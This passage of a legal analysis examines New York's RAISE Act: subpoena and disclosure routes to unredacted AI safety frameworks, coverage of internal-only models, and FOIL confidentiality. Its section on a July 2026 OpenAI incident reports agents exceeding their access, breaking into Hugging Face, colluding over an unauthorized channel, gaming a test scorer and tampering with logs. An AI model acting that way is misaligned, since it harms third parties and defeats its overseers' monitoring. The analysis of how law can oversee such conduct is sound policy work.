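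In Alston & Bird's view, DFS now has direct authority over large AI developers in general, not only those in financial services. That is right about registration and reporting, but authority to receive a company's reports doesn't automatically include authority to search its files. The subpoena power has a firm legal basis if DIGIT holds a hearing because a company has given a false address or left out an owner. If DFS subpoenaed a redacted threshold, a court would more likely than not decide that it had exceeded its authority.

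In the example, DIGIT would also have to persuade the fraud unit to adopt its suspicion, since § 404 refers to the unit's suspicion, not DIGIT's. The company would then ask a court to quash the subpoena, and it could take DFS most of a year to defend a doubtful power in a dispute over one page. If DFS lost, every other developer would know that it could refuse. DFS might do better to give the Attorney General whatever help she needs, using another part of § 404 that preserves the superintendent's ability to assist someone else's investigation.

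Selling a model to banks doesn't make its developer a financial firm. DFS can ask banks what they know about a supplier, but a bank that bought a chatbot is unlikely to have the developer's limit for biological weapons tests.

### The Attorney General's subpoena

The Attorney General has much stronger legal grounds for demanding the unredacted documents. Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets her sue anyone who commits "repeated fraudulent or illegal acts" in the course of business. It also authorizes her to issue subpoenas in connection with such a case, including to investigate before she decides whether to sue. The section applies to all industries, and an illegal act can be a violation of almost any law that applies to the business.

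In practice the request would go to the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET), the team that James announced on 17 November 2026 to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. According to StateScoop, ASSET will also cover consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, and help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users and on intimate images made with AI. It must also provide technical expertise to investigators across the Attorney General's office and develop policy proposals. ASSET will therefore have to divide its time between suspicious redactions and cases in which someone has already been harmed.

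DIGIT can readily make the referral, because the framework is public and nothing in the Act stops DIGIT from writing to the Attorney General about it. The Act expressly allows DIGIT to send her incident reports and internal-use summaries, and requires it to consider doing so. A letter describing the Binghamton result, the missing threshold and the company's thin explanation would give ASSET enough to begin.

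If ASSET issued a subpoena in July 2027, it could demand the complete framework, every earlier version, the scores from the company's own trial, and any emails about whether to redact the limit. The repealed access clause offered far less because it was restricted to one document. A subpoena can reach test records, the internal manual where another company might have put its threshold, and the full assessment behind a one-sentence summary of internal use.

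She can get only what still exists, though. The Act doesn't require developers to keep test records, so ASSET should first tell the company to preserve them. After that, the company would risk court sanctions if it deleted them.

The company's lawyers would probably first negotiate over deadlines, how many emails to hand over and who may see the documents. If that failed, the company could ask a trial court to quash the subpoena. Under the Court of Appeals' decision in *Anheuser-Busch v. Abrams* (1988), the Attorney General would then have to show her authority, the relevance of the documents and some factual basis for investigating. These requirements are easy to meet. She doesn't have to prove a violation, since the subpoena is meant to help her find out whether there was one.

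A developer could raise four main objections:

- *The suspicion is only a guess.* This would be a good objection if ASSET had nothing but the redaction itself, because the Act permits redactions. The Binghamton result makes it much weaker.
- *One redaction is not a "repeated" act.* Section 63(12) also covers conduct that affects more than one person, and a misleading framework on a public website arguably does. The company may have redacted several passages as well.
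- *The legislature repealed her right to the document.* It repealed a right to read every protocol without giving a reason. Section 1424 of the RAISE Act preserves rights and remedies under existing law, so the repeal doesn't take away a power that she had all along.
- *The page contains a trade secret.* Courts usually respond to this by restricting who may read a document and seldom refuse it to an investigator altogether.

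The company might also make constitutional objections. None of the four seems likely to defeat a well-prepared subpoena, but each can take time to resolve. If the company cooperated, ASSET might have the page by September 2027. A contested motion could delay that until the spring of 2028, and an appeal could delay it further. An earlier Attorney General subpoenaed ExxonMobil in November 2015 while investigating what it had told investors about climate change. The office was seeking vastly more than one page in that case, and it didn't sue until October 2018, after long disputes over documents.

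Section 63(12) would also give the Attorney General remedies that the RAISE Act lacks. She could ask a court to stop an illegal practice, so a judge who found a redaction unjustified might order the company to publish the passage. She could also argue that destroying retained information is an illegal act, although the RAISE Act lists no penalty for it. She could make the same argument about false statements by smaller frontier developers, although Davis Polk thought nobody could take enforcement action over them. These arguments are untested. A developer would say that the legislature deliberately chose a short list of penalties, but § 1424 is a good answer to that objection.

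A recent change to consumer law gives the Attorney General another possible ground for seeking unredacted documents. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the FAIR Business Practices Act lets her act against unfair and abusive conduct as well as deception, and removes a requirement that the conduct be "consumer-oriented". That requirement might have been an obstacle here, because the people who read safety frameworks are mostly researchers and officials. Giving a false reason for a redaction could count as deceptive, but it is much less clear whether an excessive redaction made honestly would be "unfair".

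### Disclosure in a penalty lawsuit

The Attorney General could instead sue for a penalty under the RAISE Act and request the unredacted page as evidence. New York's rules of civil procedure entitle each side to documents that are "material and necessary" to the case. If she accuses the company of breaking its own framework, the limit and the score are central to that claim. She could also question under oath the staff who ran the test and those who approved the release.

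A lawsuit makes more sense as a follow-up to the subpoena than as a replacement for it. Her complaint has to describe a violation, and without the page she would be guessing that the limit was below 45 points. The company would move to dismiss, and that motion normally pauses the exchange of documents until the judge rules on it. She could ask a court for the documents before suing, but she would generally have to show that she already has a good claim, which she couldn't yet do.

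She would be in a stronger position if the violation were visible from outside, for example if the company had redacted the limit without explaining why. She could sue over the missing explanation, since a framework without one is arguably not "compliant", and then demand the unredacted page as evidence that the redaction was also unnecessary. The company has to respond to a document request within about 20 days, but with objections and motions the page could easily take a year to arrive.

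If the dispute is about whether a redaction was necessary, a court can hardly decide it without seeing what the company removed. The judge can read the material in private and, if it is sensitive, limit access to the lawyers and their experts. DIGIT wouldn't be a party to the case, so such an order might keep its staff from ever seeing the material, even though DIGIT raised the original doubt. The Attorney General should ask early on for DIGIT's staff to be among the permitted readers.

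Most companies would rather settle than have this argument in court, particularly when the maximum penalty for a first violation is only $1 million. The Attorney General often ends investigations with a written agreement that binds the company for several years. Such an agreement could require the company to show officials every new framework in full, which could be worth more to the state than the penalty. It would restore, for that developer only, the right of access that the legislature removed.

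### A new law in 2027

The legislature could also settle the matter itself. In late October 2026, State Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 (S10731 in the Senate). According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), the bill would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. It would cover developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, which would bring in well-funded companies with no public product.

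Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't run "circles around them". He said the outside researchers who investigated the July breakout at OpenAI received limited information and had only a few days to study it. An examiner could hardly judge a risk assessment from a redacted copy. How much officials learned would depend on what the examiners had to pass on to them.

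The bill would also let the Attorney General seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including orders restricting a model's deployment in New York. It would let DIGIT limit the computing power a developer uses for training. Those provisions are likely to attract most of the opposition. Letting DIGIT read complete frameworks would be a small addition by comparison, and the legislature has passed a similar provision before.

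The bill will expire when New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Hochul, who had the access clause removed in negotiations a year earlier, has said that AI regulation will be a key topic of her next State of the State address (Wilson, *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, 24 November 2026).

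## Whether models that are never released are covered

An official who obtained a developer's unredacted framework would learn nothing from it about a model it didn't cover. This matters for models a company keeps in-house because, Narayan argues, some of the most serious risks may arise before a model reaches the public.

Both the 2025 and 2026 texts cover unreleased models, but only those with a connection to New York, which an unreleased model may not have. The 2025 text treated much of a developer's own use of a model as deployment, which triggered the duty to have a safety protocol and show it to officials. The 2026 text limits deployment to making a model available to outsiders, but most of its duties don't depend on deployment.

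### The developer's own use in the 2025 text

The New York State Legislature's 2025 bill defined deploying a frontier model as using it or making it foreseeably available to third parties. A developer whose engineers used a new model to write code for its products was deploying it, even if no customer ever saw the model. The definition set no minimum amount of use, so on a literal reading, one engineer asking the model to fix a billing program was enough.

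The exempt purposes were training or developing the model, evaluating that model or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state law. A developer could therefore train and test a model without a safety protocol for it. Before using the model for any non-exempt purpose, the developer had to implement a protocol and publish a redacted copy, and officials could then request the fuller version.

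How the definition applied to a model that helps build its successor is less clear. Suppose engineers use Model A to write the training software for Model B. The exemption was for "training or developing the frontier model", which most naturally means the model in use, Model A. Using Model A to build Model B would then fall outside the exemption and count as deployment. The exemption for evaluation supports this reading, because the drafters added "or other frontier models" there but not in the exemption for training. They had evidently thought about successors, since the protocol also had to describe tests of whether someone could use the model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

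A developer could have replied that Model B is a frontier model too, and that work on it is "developing the frontier model" in any ordinary sense. That reading would make the extra words about evaluation nearly redundant. The developer would have had a better argument if Model A had written the code for its own next round of training, since that is plainly development of Model A. The 2025 text had no rule for when a modified model becomes a new one. A company that called each new model an update of the last might have stayed within the exemption for a long time.

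The developer would have had to restrict the model's other uses, though. The exemption did not depend on a model's main purpose, so a single non-exempt use counted as deployment. For example, a developer that used Model A to test Model B and also to write marketing software would have deployed Model A.

The same definition applied to the ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have prevented the developer from using such a model internally or releasing it, though the developer could still have trained and tested it. The sponsors gave up the ban in the negotiations with Hochul. The separate duty to implement safeguards did not survive either, though DLA Piper (2025) had considered its fate unclear in December. The 2026 text does not forbid a company from using a dangerous model in-house if the company has registered and keeps the promises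 in its framework.

### What triggers each duty in the 2026 text

The New York State Legislature amended the definition of deployment to remove the developer's own use. Deploying a frontier model now means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. It doesn't include giving a third party the model for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating it. A model that only the developer's employees use is therefore not deployed.

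A developer can deploy a model without releasing it to the public. If it gives an otherwise secret model to three banks so they can check their software for security flaws, it has deployed the model. It is less clear whether a sister company counts as a third party, since the Act doesn't define the term. Sister companies are separate legal persons, which suggests that it does. But the Act combines affiliates' revenues to determine which developers are large, and a developer could argue that affiliates should be treated as one business here too.

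The narrower definition matters less than it might seem, because the transparency report is the only document that depends on it.

| Duty | Who has it | What triggers it | Applies to a model that is never deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Large frontier developers | Having trained, or begun to train, a frontier model | Yes |
| Send internal-use summaries | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Yes |
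| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | An incident involving one of the developer's frontier models | Yes |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Making a statement | Yes |
| Register with DIGIT | Large frontier developers | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | Deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | No |

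A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, so a company with enough revenue needs a framework before it has a finished model. Three of the framework's ten subjects expressly concern models the developer holds or uses internally: the decision to use a model extensively in-house, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so the framework can't address only the risks from what customers might do.

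A model becomes a frontier model only when its training passes 10^26 operations. If it escapes its developer's control early in a long training run, it may not be a frontier model yet, in which case the developer wouldn't have to report the incident.

In *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*, the law firm Mintz told clients that the Act applies to frontier models used only internally as well as to public ones. That is broadly right under either version of the Act, although Mintz mixed the two versions, giving the maximum fine as $30 million in one paragraph and $3 million in another. But a company doesn't need to publish a transparency report for an in-house model, and the Act doesn't cover the model at all without a New York connection.

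Without a transparency report, the public may never see how a company's strongest in-house model performed in tests. The company could also use that model to train a smaller one and sell the smaller one. The smaller model needs a transparency report only if it is a frontier model, and the most natural reading of the computing threshold doesn't count the operations that trained the larger model. The company might then publish no test results for either. Under the 2025 text, the smaller model would have counted as a frontier model if its computing cost exceeded $5 million, and using the larger model to train it would probably have counted as deploying the larger model.

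### Whether testing a model is internal use

The 2026 text doesn't define "internal use". A developer could argue that the term excludes training and testing, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately. On that reading, the summaries for DIGIT would not have to include an assessment of what a model might do during a risky test.

This argument is stronger for training than for testing. A company that runs a finished model on a thousand test problems is using it internally in the ordinary sense. The legislature also expressly exempted evaluation from its definition of deployment, but included no such exemption in the provisions on internal use. Training is harder to classify. Modern models attempt many tasks during reinforcement learning, and the developer rewards success, but the purpose is to change the model rather than to get the tasks done.

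The distinction matters because problems can start in training. After the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, OpenAI found evidence that its training might have inadvertently reinforced some of the behavior that led to the hack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A developer that left training out of its internal-use summaries could omit the first signs of such a problem.

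DIGIT could settle the question with a rule stating that internal use includes evaluation and any training in which a model acts on real computer systems. It would have firmer authority for this rule than for one requiring complete frameworks, because it would be explaining a term in an existing duty. A developer might still object to including training because of how the Act lists the two activities.

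### The connection with New York

Under § 1425, the Act covers a frontier model only if its development, deployment or operation takes place "in whole or in part" in New York. The 2025 text had the same limit in § 1424. This limit rarely matters for a model sold to the public, since people in New York can use it. An in-house model does not count as deployed under the 2026 text, so the state has to show that the developer developed it or is operating it at least partly in New York.

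Suppose a company trains a model in a Texas data center, and only its staff in San Francisco work on it or use it. The model has no connection with New York, so the Act doesn't apply to it. If the company sells other models in New York, it must still register and publish a framework, but the framework doesn't have to cover this model. If this model causes a critical safety incident, the company doesn't have to report the incident to DIGIT.

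A New York office may change the answer, depending on what its staff do. If three researchers in Manhattan help design the model's training, the company has developed it partly in New York. The Act sets no minimum contribution, though a court might disregard a trivial one. If the office has only sales staff and lawyers who never work with the model, it doesn't change the answer.

The harder case is an office whose engineers use the model but did not help make it. The company would argue that the model operates in Texas, where the servers are. The Attorney General could answer that a model carrying out an engineer's instructions and editing files on a computer in Manhattan operates partly in New York. Her reading is somewhat better, because "in whole or in part" suggests that a model can operate in more than one place, but the company's argument is respectable. The 2025 text would have avoided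 this dispute, because an engineer in Manhattan who used the model for ordinary work was deploying it there, wherever the servers were.

A company could try to stay outside the Act by blocking its New York staff from using an unreleased model. That would be easy for a firm with a small sales office but disruptive for one with a research team in the city. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in New York City, but DIGIT will often be unable to tell whether their staff there have worked on a particular unreleased model. Developers must list their New York offices in their disclosure statements, but they need not say what staff do there or which models they can use.

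Lawyers have described the New York connection in several ways. In December 2025, Davis Wright Tremaine told clients that coverage required "market presence", meaning that a developer made its models available to New York residents. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 text includes that condition, which would exclude every model used only in-house. The condition conflicts with the 2025 definition of deployment, which included the developer's own use, and it would greatly narrow the reach of the 2026 provisions on internal use.

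Under § 1425, the Act applies "only" to models with a New York connection, so each model probably needs its own connection to be covered. Davis Polk (2026) describes the Act as applying to frontier developers who develop, deploy or operate one or more frontier models in New York. That is a good description of who must register, since one connected model is enough, but it could also suggest that one model sold in New York brings all of a developer's other models under the Act. The Attorney General might argue for this reading, because the framework must apply to "the large frontier developer's frontier models", with no exception in that provision for models kept elsewhere.

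California's SB 53 has no such limit, as Morrison Foerster points out, and may therefore apply to activity outside California. Most companies will probably write one framework that satisfies both states and covers models that New York's law doesn't. This would give New York a fuller description, but the Attorney General would have trouble getting a penalty if a company violated the framework with a model that had no New York connection.

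### A model used only by the developer's engineers

Suppose a large company finishes a coding model in March 2027. Some of its researchers in New York helped train the model, so the connection with the state isn't in doubt. Two thousand of the company's engineers use it every day until December, when the company retires it without ever giving it to anyone else.

Under the 2025 text, the company would have deployed the model in March. By then it would have needed a protocol, appropriate safeguards, and records of any tests that the protocol or the Act required. The Attorney General could have asked for the protocol in April, and the company could not have refused because the model was secret. She would have had no right to the test results. The company could also have used one general protocol that did not name the model.

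Under the 2026 text, the company has not deployed the model, so it does not have to publish a transparency report. Its framework must still cover the model, and if the company assesses the risk of using the model in-house, it must send DIGIT a summary of the assessment. Suppose the company promises in its framework not to put any model into extensive internal use if the model disables its own activity logs in more than 1 percent of trials. The coding model disables its logs in six of 200 trials, or 3 percent. If the company lets two thousand engineers use the model anyway, it violates its framework and could owe a penalty of up to $1 million.

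DIGIT might not find out, because the company could have redacted the 1 percent limit and told DIGIT only that it considered the risk low. If the model had been released, the company would have had to publish a summary of its test results, which an official could compare with any limits visible in the framework. Nothing requires the company to publish either number for an in-house model. Losing the right to see unredacted documents therefore matters more for in-house models than for released ones.

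The 2026 text requires even less of a well-funded start-up that has no product and therefore too little revenue to count as large. It needs no framework and does not have to send internal-use summaries or register. Under the 2025 text, its spending on computing would have made it a large developer, and its first ordinary use of a model would have triggered all the duties in § 1421(1), including the duty to give officials access to its protocol.

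### A model shared with an outside evaluator

The same company might give its coding model to a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. Neither text treats this as deployment if the nonprofit only tests the model. The company can therefore get outside advice before it has the protocol required for the model by the 2025 text, or the transparency report required by the 2026 text. A rule that counted testing as deployment would have discouraged companies from seeking early advice.

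The exemptions differ if the group does anything else with the model. The 2025 exemption covered evaluating "other frontier models", so the group could have used the coding model to grade answers from a competitor's model. The 2026 exemption covers only development or evaluation of the shared model. If the group mainly wants the model to grade other models, sharing it counts as deployment, and the company must publish a transparency report. But the 2026 test is based on primary purpose, so it allows minor side uses. If an evaluator also asked the model to tidy up a spreadsheet, the arrangement would not become deployment, though it might have under the 2025 text.

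A company might call an early commercial release an evaluation. If 500 businesses use the model in their ordinary work for a month and the company asks for comments at the end, the businesses' primary purpose is use, even if the contract calls it evaluation. If only two or three partners had the model, under confidentiality agreements, an outsider would find it much harder to check whether they were using it or evaluating it.

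Sharing the model can also create a connection with New York. If the developer lets scientists from the state's research center at Binghamton run the model on Empire AI's computers, the model is operating in New York even on the narrowest reading. The Act exempts the Empire AI consortium and New York universities doing academic research, but not the developer. If an unreleased model had no other connection with the state, accepting the center's help would bring it under the Act, which gives the developer a reason to have it tested elsewhere.

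### The research model in the July 2026 incident

During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, agents broke into Hugging Face and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar scale, played a smaller part. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized channel for exchanging messages, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

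Neither text was in force in July. If the 2025 text had been, its protocol requirements probably would not have covered the research model. According to OpenAI, the model acted during training runs and evaluations, and the text excluded both from its definition of deployment. A state lawyer could argue that breaking into another company's servers is not evaluation, but the exemption depended on why the developer was using the model, not on what the model then did. OpenAI would have needed a protocol for its released models, and officials could have asked to see it, but it would not have had to cover the research model unless OpenAI also used that model for ordinary work.

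OpenAI would probably still have had to report the incident under the 2025 text. The duty to report applied to a safety incident "affecting the frontier model" and did not mention deployment. The July hack fits two of the listed kinds of incident: autonomous behavior that no user requested and a critical failure of technical controls. To be reportable, an incident also had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI itself called the hack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents could take dangerous actions that no human had directed. The company could have argued that "the frontier model" meant only a deployed one, because the phrase first appears in the list of duties before deployment. That reading seems weaker because the duty to report is in a separate subdivision.

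OpenAI could easily have met the 72-hour deadline if it started when the company understood what had happened. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and OpenAI connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day. But an OpenAI team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. If the team's knowledge counted as the company's and was enough for a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, the first report would have been due around the start of June, more than a month before the break-in. OpenAI says the significance of the agents' communication was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July. It could also have argued that unauthorized internet access alone was too little evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

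Under the 2026 text, OpenAI would not have needed a transparency report for the research model, but its framework would have had to cover the model if it had a New York connection. The reporting duty would depend mainly on whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, since the incident seems to fit none of the definition's other categories. Later findings make it easier to argue that they did. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents had worked together for days to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats and tried to tamper with logs.

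Tampering with logs is deceptive, and it subverts monitoring if the developer relies on those logs to see what its agents do. Tricking the scorer less clearly qualifies, because a scorer measures success and does not obviously control or monitor the agents. The Attorney General would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's "warning shot" statement would help her, but an attempt to cheat on a test is far less serious than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. On the evidence published in August, the case for reporting is slightly stronger than the case against.

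A California official reached the opposite conclusion under SB 53, whose definition New York largely copied. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so he may not have considered the log tampering. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

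Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation, which would exclude the July hack. New York's narrower exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception, and the test OpenAI was running measured hacking skill.

Even if this type of incident was reportable, the research model would still have needed a connection with New York. The state would have to find out where the model's researchers worked and where the model ran. Harm to a New York company is not one of the connections in § 1425, so it would not be enough that Hugging Face is based in New York City. The Attorney General could argue that agents running commands on Hugging Face's systems were operating in New York, but the argument would be weak if the servers were in other states. The state might have a simpler argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol. If New Yorkers could use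 Sol at the time, the Act would apply to that model, and an incident is reportable if it pertains to "one or more" of a developer's frontier models. OpenAI could then have had to report Sol's part in the incident, and could hardly have described it without mentioning the research model.

The internal-use summary would have been a slow substitute for an incident report. If OpenAI had filed on a calendar-quarter schedule, its summary of any assessment made in July would have been due around the end of September, a month after it published its own account. A summary from the previous quarter might have been more useful, because the first signs appeared in May, but only if OpenAI had assessed those signs as a catastrophic risk from internal use and included them.

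OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He said it had more ways to trigger state involvement.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated the hack and sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reported that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products were. New York's Attorney General could investigate a similar claim under § 63(12) of the Executive Law, which doesn't depend on whether the company had released the model. The claim would also need some connection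 with New York, but misleading statements to New York customers could provide one even if the company had built and run the model elsewhere.

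## Confidentiality and the legal limits on state demands

The RAISE Act's 2026 text exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries, but not unredacted frameworks, from the Freedom of Information Law (FOIL), under which anyone can request state records. If officials obtained an unredacted framework by rule or subpoena, they could keep it secret only under FOIL's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets and personal safety. Developers could challenge the demand itself on constitutional grounds, though most of their arguments are stronger against publication than against confidential reading by officials. Congress could also override parts of the act, but had not done so by early December 2026.

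### What the 2026 text keeps confidential

Section 1422(6), in the New York State Senate's copy, exempts from FOIL both critical safety incident reports submitted to DIGIT and reports of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one". The reference to § 1421 looks like a drafting error. Read literally, the second exemption covers a report that no developer has to file, because § 1421 covers what developers publish, while the duty to send internal-use summaries is in § 1422.

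The mistake probably came from California's SB 53, which puts the duty to send summaries in its transparency section. New York's drafters moved that duty into the reporting section but apparently forgot to change the cross-reference.

DIGIT should win if someone requesting the summaries argues that they aren't exempt from FOIL, even though New York courts read FOIL exemptions narrowly. In *Capital Newspapers v. Burns* (1986), the Court of Appeals explained that a statute can exempt a record without mentioning FOIL if the legislature clearly intended to keep it confidential. Section 1422(2) is good evidence of that intent because it requires DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially" and to restrict which staff can read them.

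A FOIL exemption generally allows an agency to refuse a request but doesn't forbid it to release the record. The staff restrictions go further, but they apply only to internal-use reports. The Act gives incident reports no equivalent protection, although state ethics law forbids employees to disclose confidential information they learn at work.

DIGIT may also send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase that isn't limited to New York agencies. DIGIT may consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before sending them, but it doesn't have to, and the recipient doesn't have to promise secrecy. The Act exempts the transmitted copies from FOIL, which protects a copy in the Attorney General's files but not one in another state, where that state's public-records law applies.

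### An unredacted framework in the state's files

FOIL presumes that state records are open unless a listed exception applies. The legislature adopted that presumption when it rewrote the law in 1977, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The 2025 text had no FOIL exemption, so the presumption would have applied to every protocol and incident report that officials received under it.

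DIGIT can't protect frameworks from disclosure just by promising secrecy. In *Washington Post v. New York State Insurance Department* (1984), the department, which later became part of DFS, had promised insurance companies to keep their board minutes confidential. The Court of Appeals held that the minutes were records under FOIL despite the promise. A DIGIT rule declaring frameworks confidential would have much the same weakness, because FOIL recognizes exemptions made by statute, not by agency rule. Banks are better protected, since the Banking Law itself makes their examination reports confidential.

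The Act's grounds for redacting a public document only partly match FOIL's exceptions.

| Ground for redaction under the Act | Closest FOIL exception | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Trade secrets, or business information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury | The company needs specific evidence |
| Cybersecurity | Information that would jeopardize the security of computer systems | Fits the protection of model weights better than test results |
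| Public safety | Information that could endanger someone's life or safety | The danger from a single number may seem remote |
| National security | None by that name | Needs a federal secrecy law or another exception |
| Federal or state law | Records that a statute specifically exempts | A contract or an agency's promise isn't enough |

The trade-secret exception will probably cause the most disputes. PEER's *New York Public Record Laws*, a guide from a group that supports public employees, summarizes it as covering trade secrets and business information whose release "would cause substantial injury to the competitive position" of the company. In *Verizon New York v. Public Service Commission* (2016), a state appellate court held that a company with a genuine trade secret doesn't also have to prove competitive injury.

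For other business information, the Court of Appeals has considered what a competitor would gain from disclosure. In *Encore College Bookstores* (1995), it let a campus bookstore's operator keep a list of assigned textbooks from a rival, because the list would have saved the rival the expense of compiling its own. In *Markowitz v. Serio* (2008), it ordered the Insurance Department to release auto insurers' policy figures by ZIP code, because the insurers had predicted competitive harm without specific evidence of it.

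A developer that spent a year designing a biological weapons test could make a good argument under *Encore* for keeping the test confidential. The 40-point limit in the earlier example is harder to protect as business information, since a competitor could do little with it. The high limit might embarrass the company, but FOIL has no exception for embarrassment. The company would have a better argument that disclosing the limit could endanger lives, because attackers could learn how much help the model might give. New York courts have generally required only a possibility of danger, so a judge might well accept this.

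DIGIT couldn't withhold a whole framework just because some pages were sensitive. In a case about police misconduct records, reproduced on FindLaw, a New York court required "particularized and specific justification" for redactions. The rest of the framework is already on the company's website, so a FOIL dispute would be about the redacted passages, and DIGIT would have to justify withholding each one.

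FOIL gives companies some warning before an agency releases their information. Under § 89(5), a company that submits information under a law or regulation can ask the agency to treat it as a trade secret. The agency must then store it separately and, if someone requests it, give the company ten business days to explain why it should stay secret. The company can go to court before the agency releases anything. This procedure covers the trade-secret exception but not the one for personal safety. It also may not cover a page that a company gives DIGIT voluntarily, because no law or regulation required the submission.

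A company answering an informal request could avoid much of this by letting an official read the page on a screen without keeping a copy. FOIL covers information that an agency keeps or that someone else holds for it, so the page would probably not become a state record, although the official's notes would.

The Attorney General's office is also subject to FOIL. During an investigation, it can usually withhold subpoenaed documents if releasing them would interfere with the case. Once the case is over, that reason no longer applies, and the company has to rely on the other exemptions. A settlement can govern how the office handles the documents, but it can't create a new exemption.

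The legislature could fix both problems by amending § 1422(6) to cite the right section and also cover any unredacted framework, test record or related document that the state obtains.

### Whether the state can keep the documents safe

If DIGIT collected complete frameworks, it would hold the security practices and test limits of every large developer in one place. That would make it an attractive target for foreign intelligence services and competitors. Governments have failed to protect more sensitive material. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management reported that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

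Regulators can also disclose documents by accident. California used to require charities to give its attorney general confidential lists of their major donors. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court noted that the attorney general's office had inadvertently posted nearly 2,000 of these filings on its website. Another risk is that an official who has read several developers' frameworks may later work for one of them.

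These are good reasons for care, but the theft of a complete framework would be much less dangerous than the theft of a model's weights, because a thief couldn't run the model with the framework alone. Developers already share parts of their safety work with contractors and outside evaluators, and their own systems are not perfectly secure, as the July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed. DFS has long experience with confidential records from banks and insurers.

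The state has a stronger case for keeping copies of some passages than of others. An official checking whether a company kept its promises needs the test limits and the results, but she rarely needs to know exactly how the company protects its model weights, which is probably the information a thief would most want. DIGIT could therefore collect the passages on testing and inspect those on cybersecurity at the company's offices.

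In September, Narayan proposed in the legal publication Lawfare that states share confidential frontier AI safety reports through an existing financial-regulatory platform, and argued that New York could do this without new legislation. Section 1422(5) already lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other governments, which supports his argument for those documents. California and Illinois have their own frontier AI laws, and their officials could compare what a developer told each state.

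A secure platform would be safer than email, but a journalist or competitor could still request a report from any participating state with a weak exemption in its public-records law. DIGIT could reduce this risk by requiring written confidentiality agreements and letting other states view but not download reports, though some states may treat even a view-only document as a public record.

Unredacted frameworks are a harder case because § 1422(5) doesn't mention them. DIGIT could argue that nothing in the Act forbids sharing them. But a developer that had handed over its framework under a New York rule could reasonably object if DIGIT then shared its trade secrets with several other states without express authority.

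### Trade secrets as property

The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property for this purpose. The Environmental Protection Agency had used Monsanto's pesticide safety data to evaluate other companies' products, and federal law allowed the agency to publish some of the data.

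The result depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, it knew the agency might disclose the data but submitted them anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products.

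*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) involved a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish the lists if it found that doing so might reduce health risks. The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the disclosure scheme, mainly because publication would destroy the value of the companies' recipes.

Both cases help a developer much more against publication than against confidential access. If a DIGIT official reads a testing method and keeps it secret, competitors still don't know it and the company can still profit from it. A takings claim against a subpoena or a rule requiring complete frameworks would therefore probably fail, unless the state planned to release the contents.

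The developer's best reply would be that the Act doesn't guarantee secrecy for a framework. The state could answer that FOIL already protects genuine trade secrets, the only part of the document that is property under *Monsanto*. A 40-point limit might not qualify as a trade secret.

An express promise of confidentiality would make the state's demand easier to defend, but under *Monsanto* it would also strengthen the company's claim if the state later published the material. That tradeoff seems acceptable if the state only wants to read the documents.

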